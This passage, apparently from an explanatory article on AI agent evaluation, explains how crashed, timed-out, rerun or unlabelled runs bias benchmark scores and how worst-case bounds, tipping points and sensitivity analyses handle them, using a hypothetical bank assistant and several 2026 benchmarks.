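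Evaluators can also set the budget so that irrelevant factors, such as machine speed, don't affect the results. Zhu and colleagues ran their models on machines of very different speeds, so they based their time limits on the slowest model. None of their 1,080 runs reached a time limit, but 23 used up their allowance of output text. The researchers scored those 23 as observed outcomes because the allowance was the same for every model.

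### How crashes can reverse a comparison

Suppose the bank tests two agents, A and B, on 200 runs each.

| Agent | Passes | Failures | Crashes | Crashes excluded | Crashes counted as failures | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 60 | 30 | 110/170 = 64.7% | 110/200 = 55% | 55% to 70% |
| B | 116 | 80 | 4 | 116/196 = 59.2% | 116/200 = 58% | 58% to 60% |

A leads by 5.5 points if crashed runs are excluded, but B leads by three if they are counted as failures. Excluding them amounts to assuming that they would have succeeded as often as the other runs, or about 19 of A's 30. Counting them as failures assumes that none would have succeeded.

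Worst-case bounds avoid both assumptions. With s successes and m crashes in n runs, the success rate without crashes would have been

s/n if every crashed run would have failed, and (s + m)/n if every crashed run would have succeeded

The width of the range is m/n, the share of runs that crashed, so adding runs at the same crash rate would not narrow it. Here A could be as much as 12 points ahead of B (70% against 58%) or five points behind (55% against 60%), so the data don't determine which is better.

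The bounds also don't account for random error. With 200 runs, each rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so neither a 3-point nor a 5.5-point lead would be convincing even if no run had crashed.

They are needed only if the crashes wouldn't happen in deployment. If A crashes because it uses too much memory, and the bank's servers have the same limit, customers will experience those crashes too. A's success rate is then 55%, and no outcome is missing. A team therefore needs to know why the runs crashed before choosing a column of the table.

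### Whether crashed runs would have succeeded

One way to find out is to remove the cause of the crashes and rerun the tasks. Anthropic did this with Terminal-Bench 2.0, using the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six levels of computing resources. At the strictest level, the system killed a run as soon as it exceeded the resources recommended for its task, while the loosest level had no cap.

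| Resources | Runs ending in an infrastructure error | Change in score from the strictest level |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | Within random noise |
| No cap | 0.5% | +6 points |

Between the first two levels, errors fell by 3.7 points but the score did not clearly rise. Anthropic concludes that most of the tasks that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway, because the agent was pursuing an approach that wasn't leading to a solution when it hit the limit. The scores alone are weak evidence for this, because even if half of the runs that no longer crashed had passed, the score would have risen by only about 1.9 points, which would be hard to distinguish from noise. But Anthropic also reports seeing this pattern in the runs themselves.

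If nearly all crashed runs would have failed anyway, excluding them inflates the score. For example, if 50% of all runs pass and 5.8% crash, excluding the crashes raises the score to 50/94.2 = 53.1%.

Above three times the recommended resources, errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost four. Even if every rescued run had passed, that would explain less than half of the rise. According to Anthropic, the extra memory let the agent use approaches that had been impossible before, such as installing large packages or running tests that need a lot of memory. Adding resources beyond that level therefore makes the test easier rather than repairing a fault. Anthropic suggests capping resources at about three times the recommended amount for this benchmark, and being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below three points unless the resources are documented and matched.

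The effect depends on the tasks. Five times the baseline memory raised scores by only 1.54 points on 227 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs that need less memory. Anthropic has also noticed pass rates varying with the time of day, but it hasn't measured the effect. The variation is probably because its servers respond more slowly when busy.

Other crashes hit runs that would have succeeded. Buchanan and colleagues describe how the Chinese developer Z.ai had earlier repaired Terminal-Bench 2.0 by installing a system utility whose absence had crashed the agent and fixing several other faults in the tasks' environments. Z.ai reports that these fixes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. A missing utility can stop an agent that is doing well, whereas an agent that runs out of memory has often chosen a poor approach. Counting every crash as a failure would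 therefore be roughly right for many of Anthropic's crashes but wrong for many of Z.ai's.

To analyze why agents fail, Buchanan and colleagues kept only runs that ended in a pass, a wrong answer or a timeout. They excluded the other runs, about 27% of the total, which had ended in sandbox crashes, authentication errors, interruptions by the model's provider and similar faults. If 60% of the remaining runs passed, the worst-case bounds on the pass rate for all runs would be 43.8% (every excluded run would have failed) and 70.8% (every one would have passed). The real uncertainty is probably much smaller, because a failed login is weak evidence of how well the agent would have done. But the 27% figure doesn't show whether the faults affected all agents equally, which matters when comparing them.

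### Rules in four benchmarks

Benchmarks handle these endings differently. In *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents have eight hours to make each of 32 scientific programs run faster. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests how an agent that has delegated parts of a task to subagents handles their results when they arrive while it is still working. In *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents repair and set up servers, databases and storage systems. The table compares their rules with those of AGIBenchmark.

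| Benchmark | Outside fault | Timeout or failure that the agent caused | Run that can't be graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate Bench | No score; a replacement run fixed in advance counts, whatever its result | Scored; after a timeout, the grade of the program left behind counts | No score; tasks whose grading never worked are removed for every agent |
| Async-RBench | Rerun in the same slot | Scored; zero for the response if the agent stops before the result it should respond to arrives | Reviewed separately, not counted as zero |
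| InfraBench | Retried without a score if it occurs before the agent starts | Graded on the state left behind | Zero |
| AGIBenchmark | Rerun once with the same random seed; both records kept | Graded on the final state | Lower and upper bounds if the rerun fails too |

All four keep a run in the average when the agent caused it to end early. They differ most on faults that occur partway through a run. If the model's provider has an outage in the third hour, Accelerate Bench replaces the run. InfraBench sends any run that exits abnormally after the agent has started to the grading program, so the same outage would apparently count against the agent.

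Gao and colleagues have a good reason to score a run as zero when its environment fails, because their agents have full control of the machines and can cut off the network or wipe a disk. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time and wrecks its environment in half of its failures. If each wrecked run were retried once, the agent's score would rise from 50% to 62.5%. Scoring these runs as zero prevents that increase, but it also penalizes agents for some outages they didn't cause.

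AGIBenchmark has the most cautious rule for runs that can't be graded, but none of its 1,080 runs was missing or impossible to score, so the rule had no effect on the results and the lower and upper bounds were equal.

Some Accelerate Bench runs also ended in a way that none of the columns covers. Anthropic's safety system stopped three of Claude Opus 5.5's 32 runs because it flagged them as involving cybersecurity or biology. The benchmark's score is the average share of running time that the agent saves. Opus scores 59.4% if the three runs count as zero and 65.6% if only the other 29 are counted. Liu and colleagues also calculate a score of 65.2% using Claude Sonnet 5.5's results on the three tasks, since some products pass a blocked request to another model.

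The best figure for a company that sends every request to Opus is 59.4%, because its runs would be stopped in the same way. A company whose software switches models automatically would get something closer to 65.2%. The worst-case bounds are 59.4% and 68.8%. Sonnet's score of 67.4% is between them, so Opus could in principle have come first, but only by saving an average of about 85% of the running time on the three tasks.

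### How reruns select

Rerunning a crashed task, rather than dropping it, keeps the task in the average, but the runs that eventually finish may not be typical of the agent.

Suppose the bank's agent has two ways of handling a dispute and picks each half the time. The light approach succeeds 80% of the time. The heavy approach would succeed 20% of the time with unlimited memory, but it always exceeds the agent's memory limit. The overall success rate is 40% with the limit and 50% without it. If the bank treats memory crashes as faults and reruns each one until the agent finishes, it will measure 80%, because only runs using the light approach finish.

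Faults unrelated to the agent's choices can still bias the sample of completed runs toward short ones. If an outage has a 5% chance of occurring each hour, a one-hour run finishes 95% of the time and an eight-hour run only 66%. Suppose an agent gives up after an hour in half of its runs, with 20% success, and works for eight hours in the other half, with 60% success. Its true success rate is 40%. If the bank restarts the run from scratch after every outage, short runs make up 59% of completed runs, and the measured success rate falls to about 36%.

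Resuming an interrupted run avoids this problem but can extend the budget. In an earlier version of Accelerate Bench, eight agents produced 768 scored runs, while another 345 ended without a score because of provider failures, other infrastructure faults or unexplained errors. Some of the runs that replaced these were continuations, which resumed the interrupted session with a new eight-hour limit. In an earlier set of runs, ten of 91 continuations took more than eight hours when added to the session they resumed. A stricter rule would give a continuation only the time left from the original limit.

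Choosing which runs to check after seeing the scores adds another bias. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, and its team looks for faults only in failed runs. The team finds faults in a tenth of them and reruns those, which raises the score from 50% to 52.5% on average. The unchecked successful runs may have had just as many faults. The decision to rerun should depend on the recorded cause, with the same rule for passes and failures. Liu and colleagues remove the choice altogether by fixing the replacement in advance and accepting its result.

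Two runs with the same random seed can give different results. AGIBenchmark's operators accidentally ran 11 tasks twice while moving work between rented machines. In the three pairs that ran on the same machine, the two runs were identical. In all eight pairs that ran on machines with different graphics drivers, the runs differed, sometimes in score or in how the run ended. Zhu and colleagues used an assignment table made before the runs to decide which copy to keep, so they couldn't pick the one with the better result.

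### Scoring forecasts when runs are cut short

Some agents report, at each step, how likely they are to succeed. A company might use these forecasts to decide when to hand a task to a person, so it needs to know whether runs given a 70% chance succeed about 70% of the time. This is difficult to check when many runs hit a step limit and their outcomes are unknown. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) proposes a way to score the forecasts from such runs.

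Their method starts from a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probability. One example is the log score. A forecast F earns log F if the run succeeds and log(1 − F) if it fails, so higher scores, closer to zero, are better. For a finished run with outcome Y, the score is

sum over steps t of wₜ × S(Fₜ, Y)

where S is the scoring rule, Fₜ is the forecast at step t, and the weights wₜ are positive and chosen in advance. The correct forecast at each step is the chance of eventual success given the prefix so far.

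If a step limit stops the run, Y is unknown. The method replaces it with q, the chance that the run would have succeeded if it had continued from the point where it stopped:

sum over observed steps of wₜ × [q × S(Fₜ, 1) + (1 − q) × S(Fₜ, 0)]

Suppose q is 0.4 and the agent forecast 70%. With natural logarithms, its score for that step is 0.4 × log 0.7 + 0.6 × log 0.3 = −0.87. A forecast of 40% would have scored −0.67, the best possible score, so the formula still rewards the honest answer.

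Estimating q is difficult. A team can continue many copies of the run from the stopping point, but that may take more compute than the original evaluation. When no estimate exists, Raghu and colleagues set q to zero, which treats every stopped run as a failure. They acknowledge that this changes what the score rewards, because the best forecast becomes the chance that the run will finish within the limit and succeed.

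Suppose 100 runs have reached the same point. Within the limit, 30 will succeed and 20 will fail. The other 50 will hit the limit, and 20 of those would have succeeded with more time. The chance of eventual success is 50%, but the chance of success within the limit is 30%. With q set to zero, a forecast of 50% scores −0.69 on average and a forecast of 30% scores −0.61, so an agent that correctly predicts eventual success scores worse than one that predicts success within the limit. That is fine if the company cares about success within the limit and asked the agent to forecast that.

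The method assumes that, for a given task, the stopping time is independent of when the outcome would have been decided. It also assumes that the stop adds no information about that outcome once the steps before it are known. A fixed limit of 30 steps satisfies both assumptions, but a monitor that stops runs because they look likely to fail does not.

Suppose half of the runs with a certain prefix would succeed, and a monitor with access to a hidden test stops 80% of those that would fail and 20% of those that would succeed. Only 20% of the stopped runs would have succeeded, but a team that estimates q from the prefix alone will use 50%. The stopped runs' outcomes are missing not at random, like those of the bank's abandoned disputes. Raghu and colleagues say such cases need other methods, such as weighting by the chance of being stopped or a doubly robust estimator.

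The scoring was tested with one model, Gemma 4 31B. On Tau2-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, the model's stated confidence was nearly always between 90% and 100%. Adjusting these forecasts to match observed success rates hardly changed how well they ranked successful runs above failed ones, but it raised their average log score by 5.67. The original forecasts scored far worse than always predicting the average success rate, and the adjusted ones scored only 0.008 better than that baseline, so the model's confidence contained almost no useful information about which runs would succeed.

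The test with real step limits used WebShop, a simulated online shop. Raghu and colleagues excluded 192 of the 500 runs because they ended when the agent wrote something the software couldn't parse, and such failures are probably related to success. Of the remaining 308 runs, 163 finished in about ten steps on average and 145 hit the 30-step limit. The model's average stated confidence was almost the same in both groups, though the runs that hit the limit were probably on harder tasks.

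The average log score was −0.816 for the finished runs alone. Including the stopped runs as failures raised it by 0.159 (95% interval 0.133 to 0.188), to −0.657. The score rose without any improvement in the forecasts, because most of the adjusted forecasts were below 50% and a low forecast scores well when the run counts as a failure. Another set of forecasts, based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, averaged above 50%, and its score fell by 2.07.

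The size of the change therefore depends on setting q to zero. The stopped runs averaged about −0.48, which is what a constant forecast of 38% would score if every run failed. With that forecast, the rise would be only about half as large if a third of the stopped runs would have succeeded. The interval of 0.133 to 0.188 doesn't reflect this uncertainty. The score also doesn't cover the excluded runs, which were 38% of the total, although a shop that deployed this agent would have to deal with its malformed requests.

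## Testing how far the result depends on unverifiable assumptions

The confidence interval around a corrected score usually covers only random error, not error from a false assumption behind the correction. A team can test only some of those assumptions.

### What a team can check

A team can check overlap and balance. Checking balance means comparing the weighted labelled cases with the target on recorded features, preferably features not used to build the weights. The bank's weights were built to match the topic shares, so comparing topics would not test them. If 30% of deployed conversations run past ten turns but only 12% of the weighted labelled ones do, the weights have left a difference that could affect the score.

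Both checks depend on which features the team uses. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* compares MATH, a set of competition math problems, with MATH-P-Hard, which contains altered versions that need different reasoning. It measures overlap by the average squared weight, which is 1 when the two sets look identical. Most of the simpler text models gave values close to 1. With ordinary importance weights, such values would mean an effective sample size close to the full number of cases, which looks reassuring. GPT-4.1 gave a much larger value, apparently because it detected the difference in reasoning that the simpler models missed.

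The existing data cannot rule out concept shift or an unrecorded cause of missing labels, because both concern outcomes that nobody has observed. When Ulichney and Coston introduced these problems in simulations, every method they tried became more biased. A team can still work out how severe either problem would have to be to change its conclusion.

### The tipping point

Suppose the bank will release its assistant only if it succeeds in at least 70% of conversations. It samples 1,000 conversations, and its experts label 600 of them, of which 480 (80%) succeed. To reach 700 successes, the assistant needs 220 among the 400 unlabelled conversations, or 55%. In general, if a share ℓ of the cases has labels, s is their success rate and T is the threshold, then

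tipping point = (T − ℓs) / (1 − ℓ)

The tipping point here is (0.70 − 0.6 × 0.80)/0.4 = 55%. The worst-case bounds are 48% and 88%, so the labels alone can't settle whether the overall success rate reaches 70%. The tipping point narrows the question for the bank to whether the success rate among unlabelled cases is at least 55%. Random error in the labelled success rate also shifts the tipping point, which rises to about 60% if that rate is 76.8%, the lower end of its 95% interval.

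The bank's result would hold even if the unlabelled conversations did 25 points worse than the labelled ones, but this margin may be less safe than it looks because the unlabelled conversations may be harder. *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2025), which concerns clinical trials, describes comparing the patients who left with those who stayed as an essential first step, and warns against interpreting a tipping point in isolation.

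In the bank's comparison, the experts labelled 400 account questions and 200 disputes, leaving 100 account questions and 300 disputes unlabelled. At the usual success rates of 90% for account questions and 60% for disputes, the unlabelled conversations would contain 90 + 180 = 270 successes, or 67.5%. That rate is 12.5 points above the tipping point instead of 25, and it brings the overall estimate to 75%.

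That margin would disappear if the unlabelled disputes succeeded only 43% of the time while the unlabelled account questions still succeeded 90% of the time. The assistant settles 80% of small disputes and 40% of large ones, so this would happen if large disputes made up half of the labelled disputes but 92% of the unlabelled ones. Experts could produce this pattern by putting off complicated cases. If they did, three-quarters of all disputes would be large, which the bank can check by looking up the amounts. When no such record exists, following up a random 100 of the unlabelled conversations would give a direct estimate of their success rate. If 67 succeeded, the 95% interval would run from about 58% to 76%, with its lower end just above the tipping point.

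*MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models' confidence matches their abilities, shows how much assumptions about missing data can change a result. In one experiment, API failures left about 28% of the data missing. The main result was a 72.9% reduction in an error measure between two conditions. Weighting for recorded causes of missingness gave the same figure, and counting missing responses as incorrect gave 55.5%. Allowing the missingness to depend moderately on the unseen outcome gave a range from 12.3% to 77.8%. The agreement between the original and weighted figures is only weak evidence that the missing data did not bias the result, because weighting can correct only for recorded causes. All four analyses show a reduction, but its size is very uncertain.

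### Turning the strength of a hidden factor into a bound

A tipping point works well for missing labels. For shifted inputs, *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* gives a formula that converts an assumed strength of unmeasured differences into a limit on the error of a doubly robust estimate:

error ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

The bank can measure the last two factors but must assume values for the first three. Suppose half of the 200 disputes in its test set are large, compared with three-quarters in deployment, and nobody recorded the amounts. Correcting for topic gives an estimate of 75%, but the true rate is 70%.

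| Factor | Meaning | Value for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| σ | Typical error in predicting outcomes from the recorded features | 0.346 |
| ν | Square root of the average squared weight | 1.25 |
| C_Y | Square root of the share of the remaining variation in outcomes that the hidden factor explains | 0.258 |
| C_D | Square root of the proportional increase in the average squared weight if the weights included the hidden factor | 0.447 |
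| ρ | Strength of the correlation between the hidden factor's effects on predictions and on weights | 1 |

The product is 0.05, so the true rate could be as low as 70%, and it is in fact 70%. A hidden factor biases the estimate little if it affects only the outcome or only the mix of cases, because one of the numbers being multiplied is then zero.

The bank doesn't know the last three values, but it can compare them with those of a feature it did record. If it treats topic as unrecorded, C_Y × C_D is 0.245. A product of 0.115 would bring the estimate down to 70%, so the estimate stays above 70% unless something unrecorded matters about half as much as topic. Whether such a factor exists is a judgment about the bank's customers, which people who know the business can dispute. Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language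 Model Evaluation*, suggest a similar comparison for missing human ratings. They ask how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be related to both the missingness and the ratings to overturn a result.

The paper's main evaluation experiment used GPT-4.1's performance on MATH to estimate its performance on MATH-P-Hard and on MATH-P-Simple, which changes only surface details such as the numbers. The ordinary doubly robust estimate overestimated performance on both, but by less on MATH-P-Simple. The researchers then raised the assumed strength, ρ × C_Y × C_D, until the bound matched the true performance. They needed a much larger value for MATH-P-Hard.

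This shows that the ordinary correction can miss a lot, but it is only weak evidence that the bound works in practice. A large enough assumed strength will match any overestimate, and the researchers needed target labels to find the right one. A team with those labels wouldn't need the bound. The formula also assumes overlap on the hidden factors. The researchers expected GPT-4.1's training data to include the MATH problems but not the altered ones. If that was true of every problem, the source contains no unfamiliar problems, and no finite bound applies. A change in the bank's refund rules would cause the same difficulty, because every old label predates it.

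Other experiments used the bound to train models instead of evaluating them. With Amazon reviews, the researchers hid a random selection of the ten features that determined the outcome, and repeated this 100 times. The bound's advantage over ordinary doubly robust training grew with the true strength of the hidden features. With two real datasets, they tried 11 assumed strengths. The best was about 0.8 for predicting how positive readers find a sentence and about 0.06 for detecting hate speech. Values above the best one made performance worse. With the bank's σ and ν, a strength of 0.06 would give a margin of 2.6 points and 0.8 would give a margin of 35, so a team can't just reuse a value from another dataset.

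### Why similar dropout rates prove little

Many experimenters use a weaker argument. They test whether dropout differs between groups and, if the difference isn't statistically significant, conclude that dropout did no harm. *Testing Attrition Bias in Field Experiments* (Ghanem, Hirshleifer and Ortiz-Becerra, 2019) reviewed field experiments in economics and found that 79% reported such a test.

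In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain talk aloud with GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The model argued one side in one group, the other side in a second, and had no assigned position in a third. A control group only recorded its own views. Of the 870 people who passed the first attention check, 616 reached the final analysis, an attrition rate of 29.2%. A test for differences in attrition between the four groups gave p = 0.064, which the researchers took to suggest that dropout was unrelated to the group.

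A p-value of 0.064 is mild evidence that dropout rates differed between the groups, and it gives no support for treating them as equal. If the groups started at about the same size, the reported test statistic implies a gap of roughly 8 to 12 percentage points between the highest and lowest dropout rates. Even if two groups had identical observed rates, the 95% confidence interval would have included a true gap of up to 8.5 points.

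Significance also depends on the size of the study. In *Good Question!* (2026), an experiment on upvoting questions online, attrition ranged from 28.5% to 32.8% across three groups. This 4.3-point gap gave p < 0.001 because the experiment began with 33,600 questions. The published plan for *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), a study of TikTok and American views of China, calls for corrected results only if the difference in attrition reaches p < 0.05. Under such a rule, a large gap can go uncorrected in a small study because it isn't statistically significant. Researchers would do better to decide in advance how large a gap would be harmless, and then show that the whole confidence interval falls below it.

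Equal dropout rates can still leave a comparison seriously biased. Suppose the bank tests two equally good versions of its assistant on 100 customers each. In each group, half are experienced customers, who succeed 90% of the time, and half are new, who succeed 50% of the time. Version A's long answers drive away 30 new customers, and version B's slow explanations drive away 30 experienced ones.

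| Version | Dropout | New customers left | Experienced customers left | Measured success | True success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 20 | 50 | 55/70 = 78.6% | 70% |
| B | 30% | 50 | 20 | 43/70 = 61.4% | 70% |

*The Online Laboratory* (2010) described this possibility, and *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022) notes that equal attrition rates don't rule out bias. A common remedy is to remove the best or worst outcomes from the groups with less attrition until the remaining shares match, but this removes nothing when the rates are already equal. *Good Question!* used this method where rates differed, removing up to 6% of a group. The benefit of one upvote remained, but the range for two upvotes included zero.

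Ghanem and colleagues recommend comparing outcomes measured before the experiment across four sets of people: those who stayed and those who left, in both the treated and control groups. They apply this to Progresa, a Mexican program that paid poor families whose children attended school. Attrition differed by only 0.7 percentage points between the two groups, yet about 87% of the children who stayed in the data had been enrolled in school at the start, compared with 61% of those who left. This pattern was nearly the same in both groups, so the estimated effect may well be right for children like those who stayed, but it doesn't necessarily apply to everyone in the study. Unequal attrition can be harmless if it is unrelated to the outcome.

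Frantzi and colleagues have better evidence than their attrition test. Among the people who finished, the groups' average opinions before the conversation differed by at most 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Of the 254 people who dropped out, 107 never opened the conversation app and 92 opened it but had no conversation, so what the model said can't have caused most of the dropout. But people with similar opinions can differ in how easily they are persuaded, and technical failures could vary by group, since only three of the four groups needed a live call with the model.

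A tipping-point calculation is more informative. Compared with the control group, opinions moved 0.91 points towards "not far enough" in one group and 0.40 points towards "too far" in another. If each group lost 29.2% of its members, the first effect would disappear only if the difference among the missing people were 2.2 points in the opposite direction. That is larger than the standard deviation of opinion change in any group, so this effect looks fairly secure. The second effect would disappear if the opposite difference were one point, which is more plausible.

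Better study design can prevent some dropout after random assignment. *The Online Laboratory* suggests first giving everyone the same tedious but well-paid task, so that people who are likely to quit do so before they are assigned to a group. In a voice study, requiring a working test call before assignment would serve the same purpose.

### What a report should state

Readers can judge these assumptions only if the report includes the necessary figures. For example, the percentage of participants who are missing depends on the stage at which counting starts. Frantzi and colleagues' 29.2% is a share of the 870 people who passed the first check, but 43% of the 1,082 who had accepted the study are missing from the analysis. Readers can calculate both percentages because the researchers published the count at each stage.

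The report should also state when the team set its analysis rules. Zhu and colleagues recorded AGIBenchmark's main measures and denominators before the formal runs, and disclosed which analyses they chose after seeing scores. They also kept runs in the average when the agent never reached the event under study, such as an ambiguous reply from a tool. Which runs reach the event depends on the agent, so if they had dropped the rest, they would have compared models on differently selected sets of runs.

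The bank's report could fit in a short table.

| Item | What the bank reports |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Share of retail customers' phone-app conversations in March that resolved the customer's problem, as judged by experts |
| Sampling frame | The log of 10,000 conversations. It omits 2,000 from customers who opted out or attached a file, and the result does not cover them |
| Counts | 12,000 eligible, 10,000 logged, 1,000 sampled at random, 600 labelled, 600 scored. The 400 unlabelled are 100 account questions and 300 disputes that the experts had not reached by the deadline |
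| Exclusion rules | Fixed before labelling began: remove only conversations by bank staff. The sample contained none |
| Weights | 1.25 for account questions and 2.5 for disputes; effective sample size 533 |
| Main result | 75%, with a 95% interval of 71% to 79%, if labels are missing at random within each topic |
| Rival assumptions | 80% if labels are missing completely at random; 70% if three-quarters of all disputes are large but only half of the labelled ones are; 48% to 88% with no assumption about the unlabelled conversations |
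| Tipping point | The sample meets the 70% threshold if at least 55% of the unlabelled conversations succeeded |

A reader who disagrees with the bank's assumed success rate for the unlabelled conversations can substitute another. Each ten-point change in that rate moves the overall score by four points.
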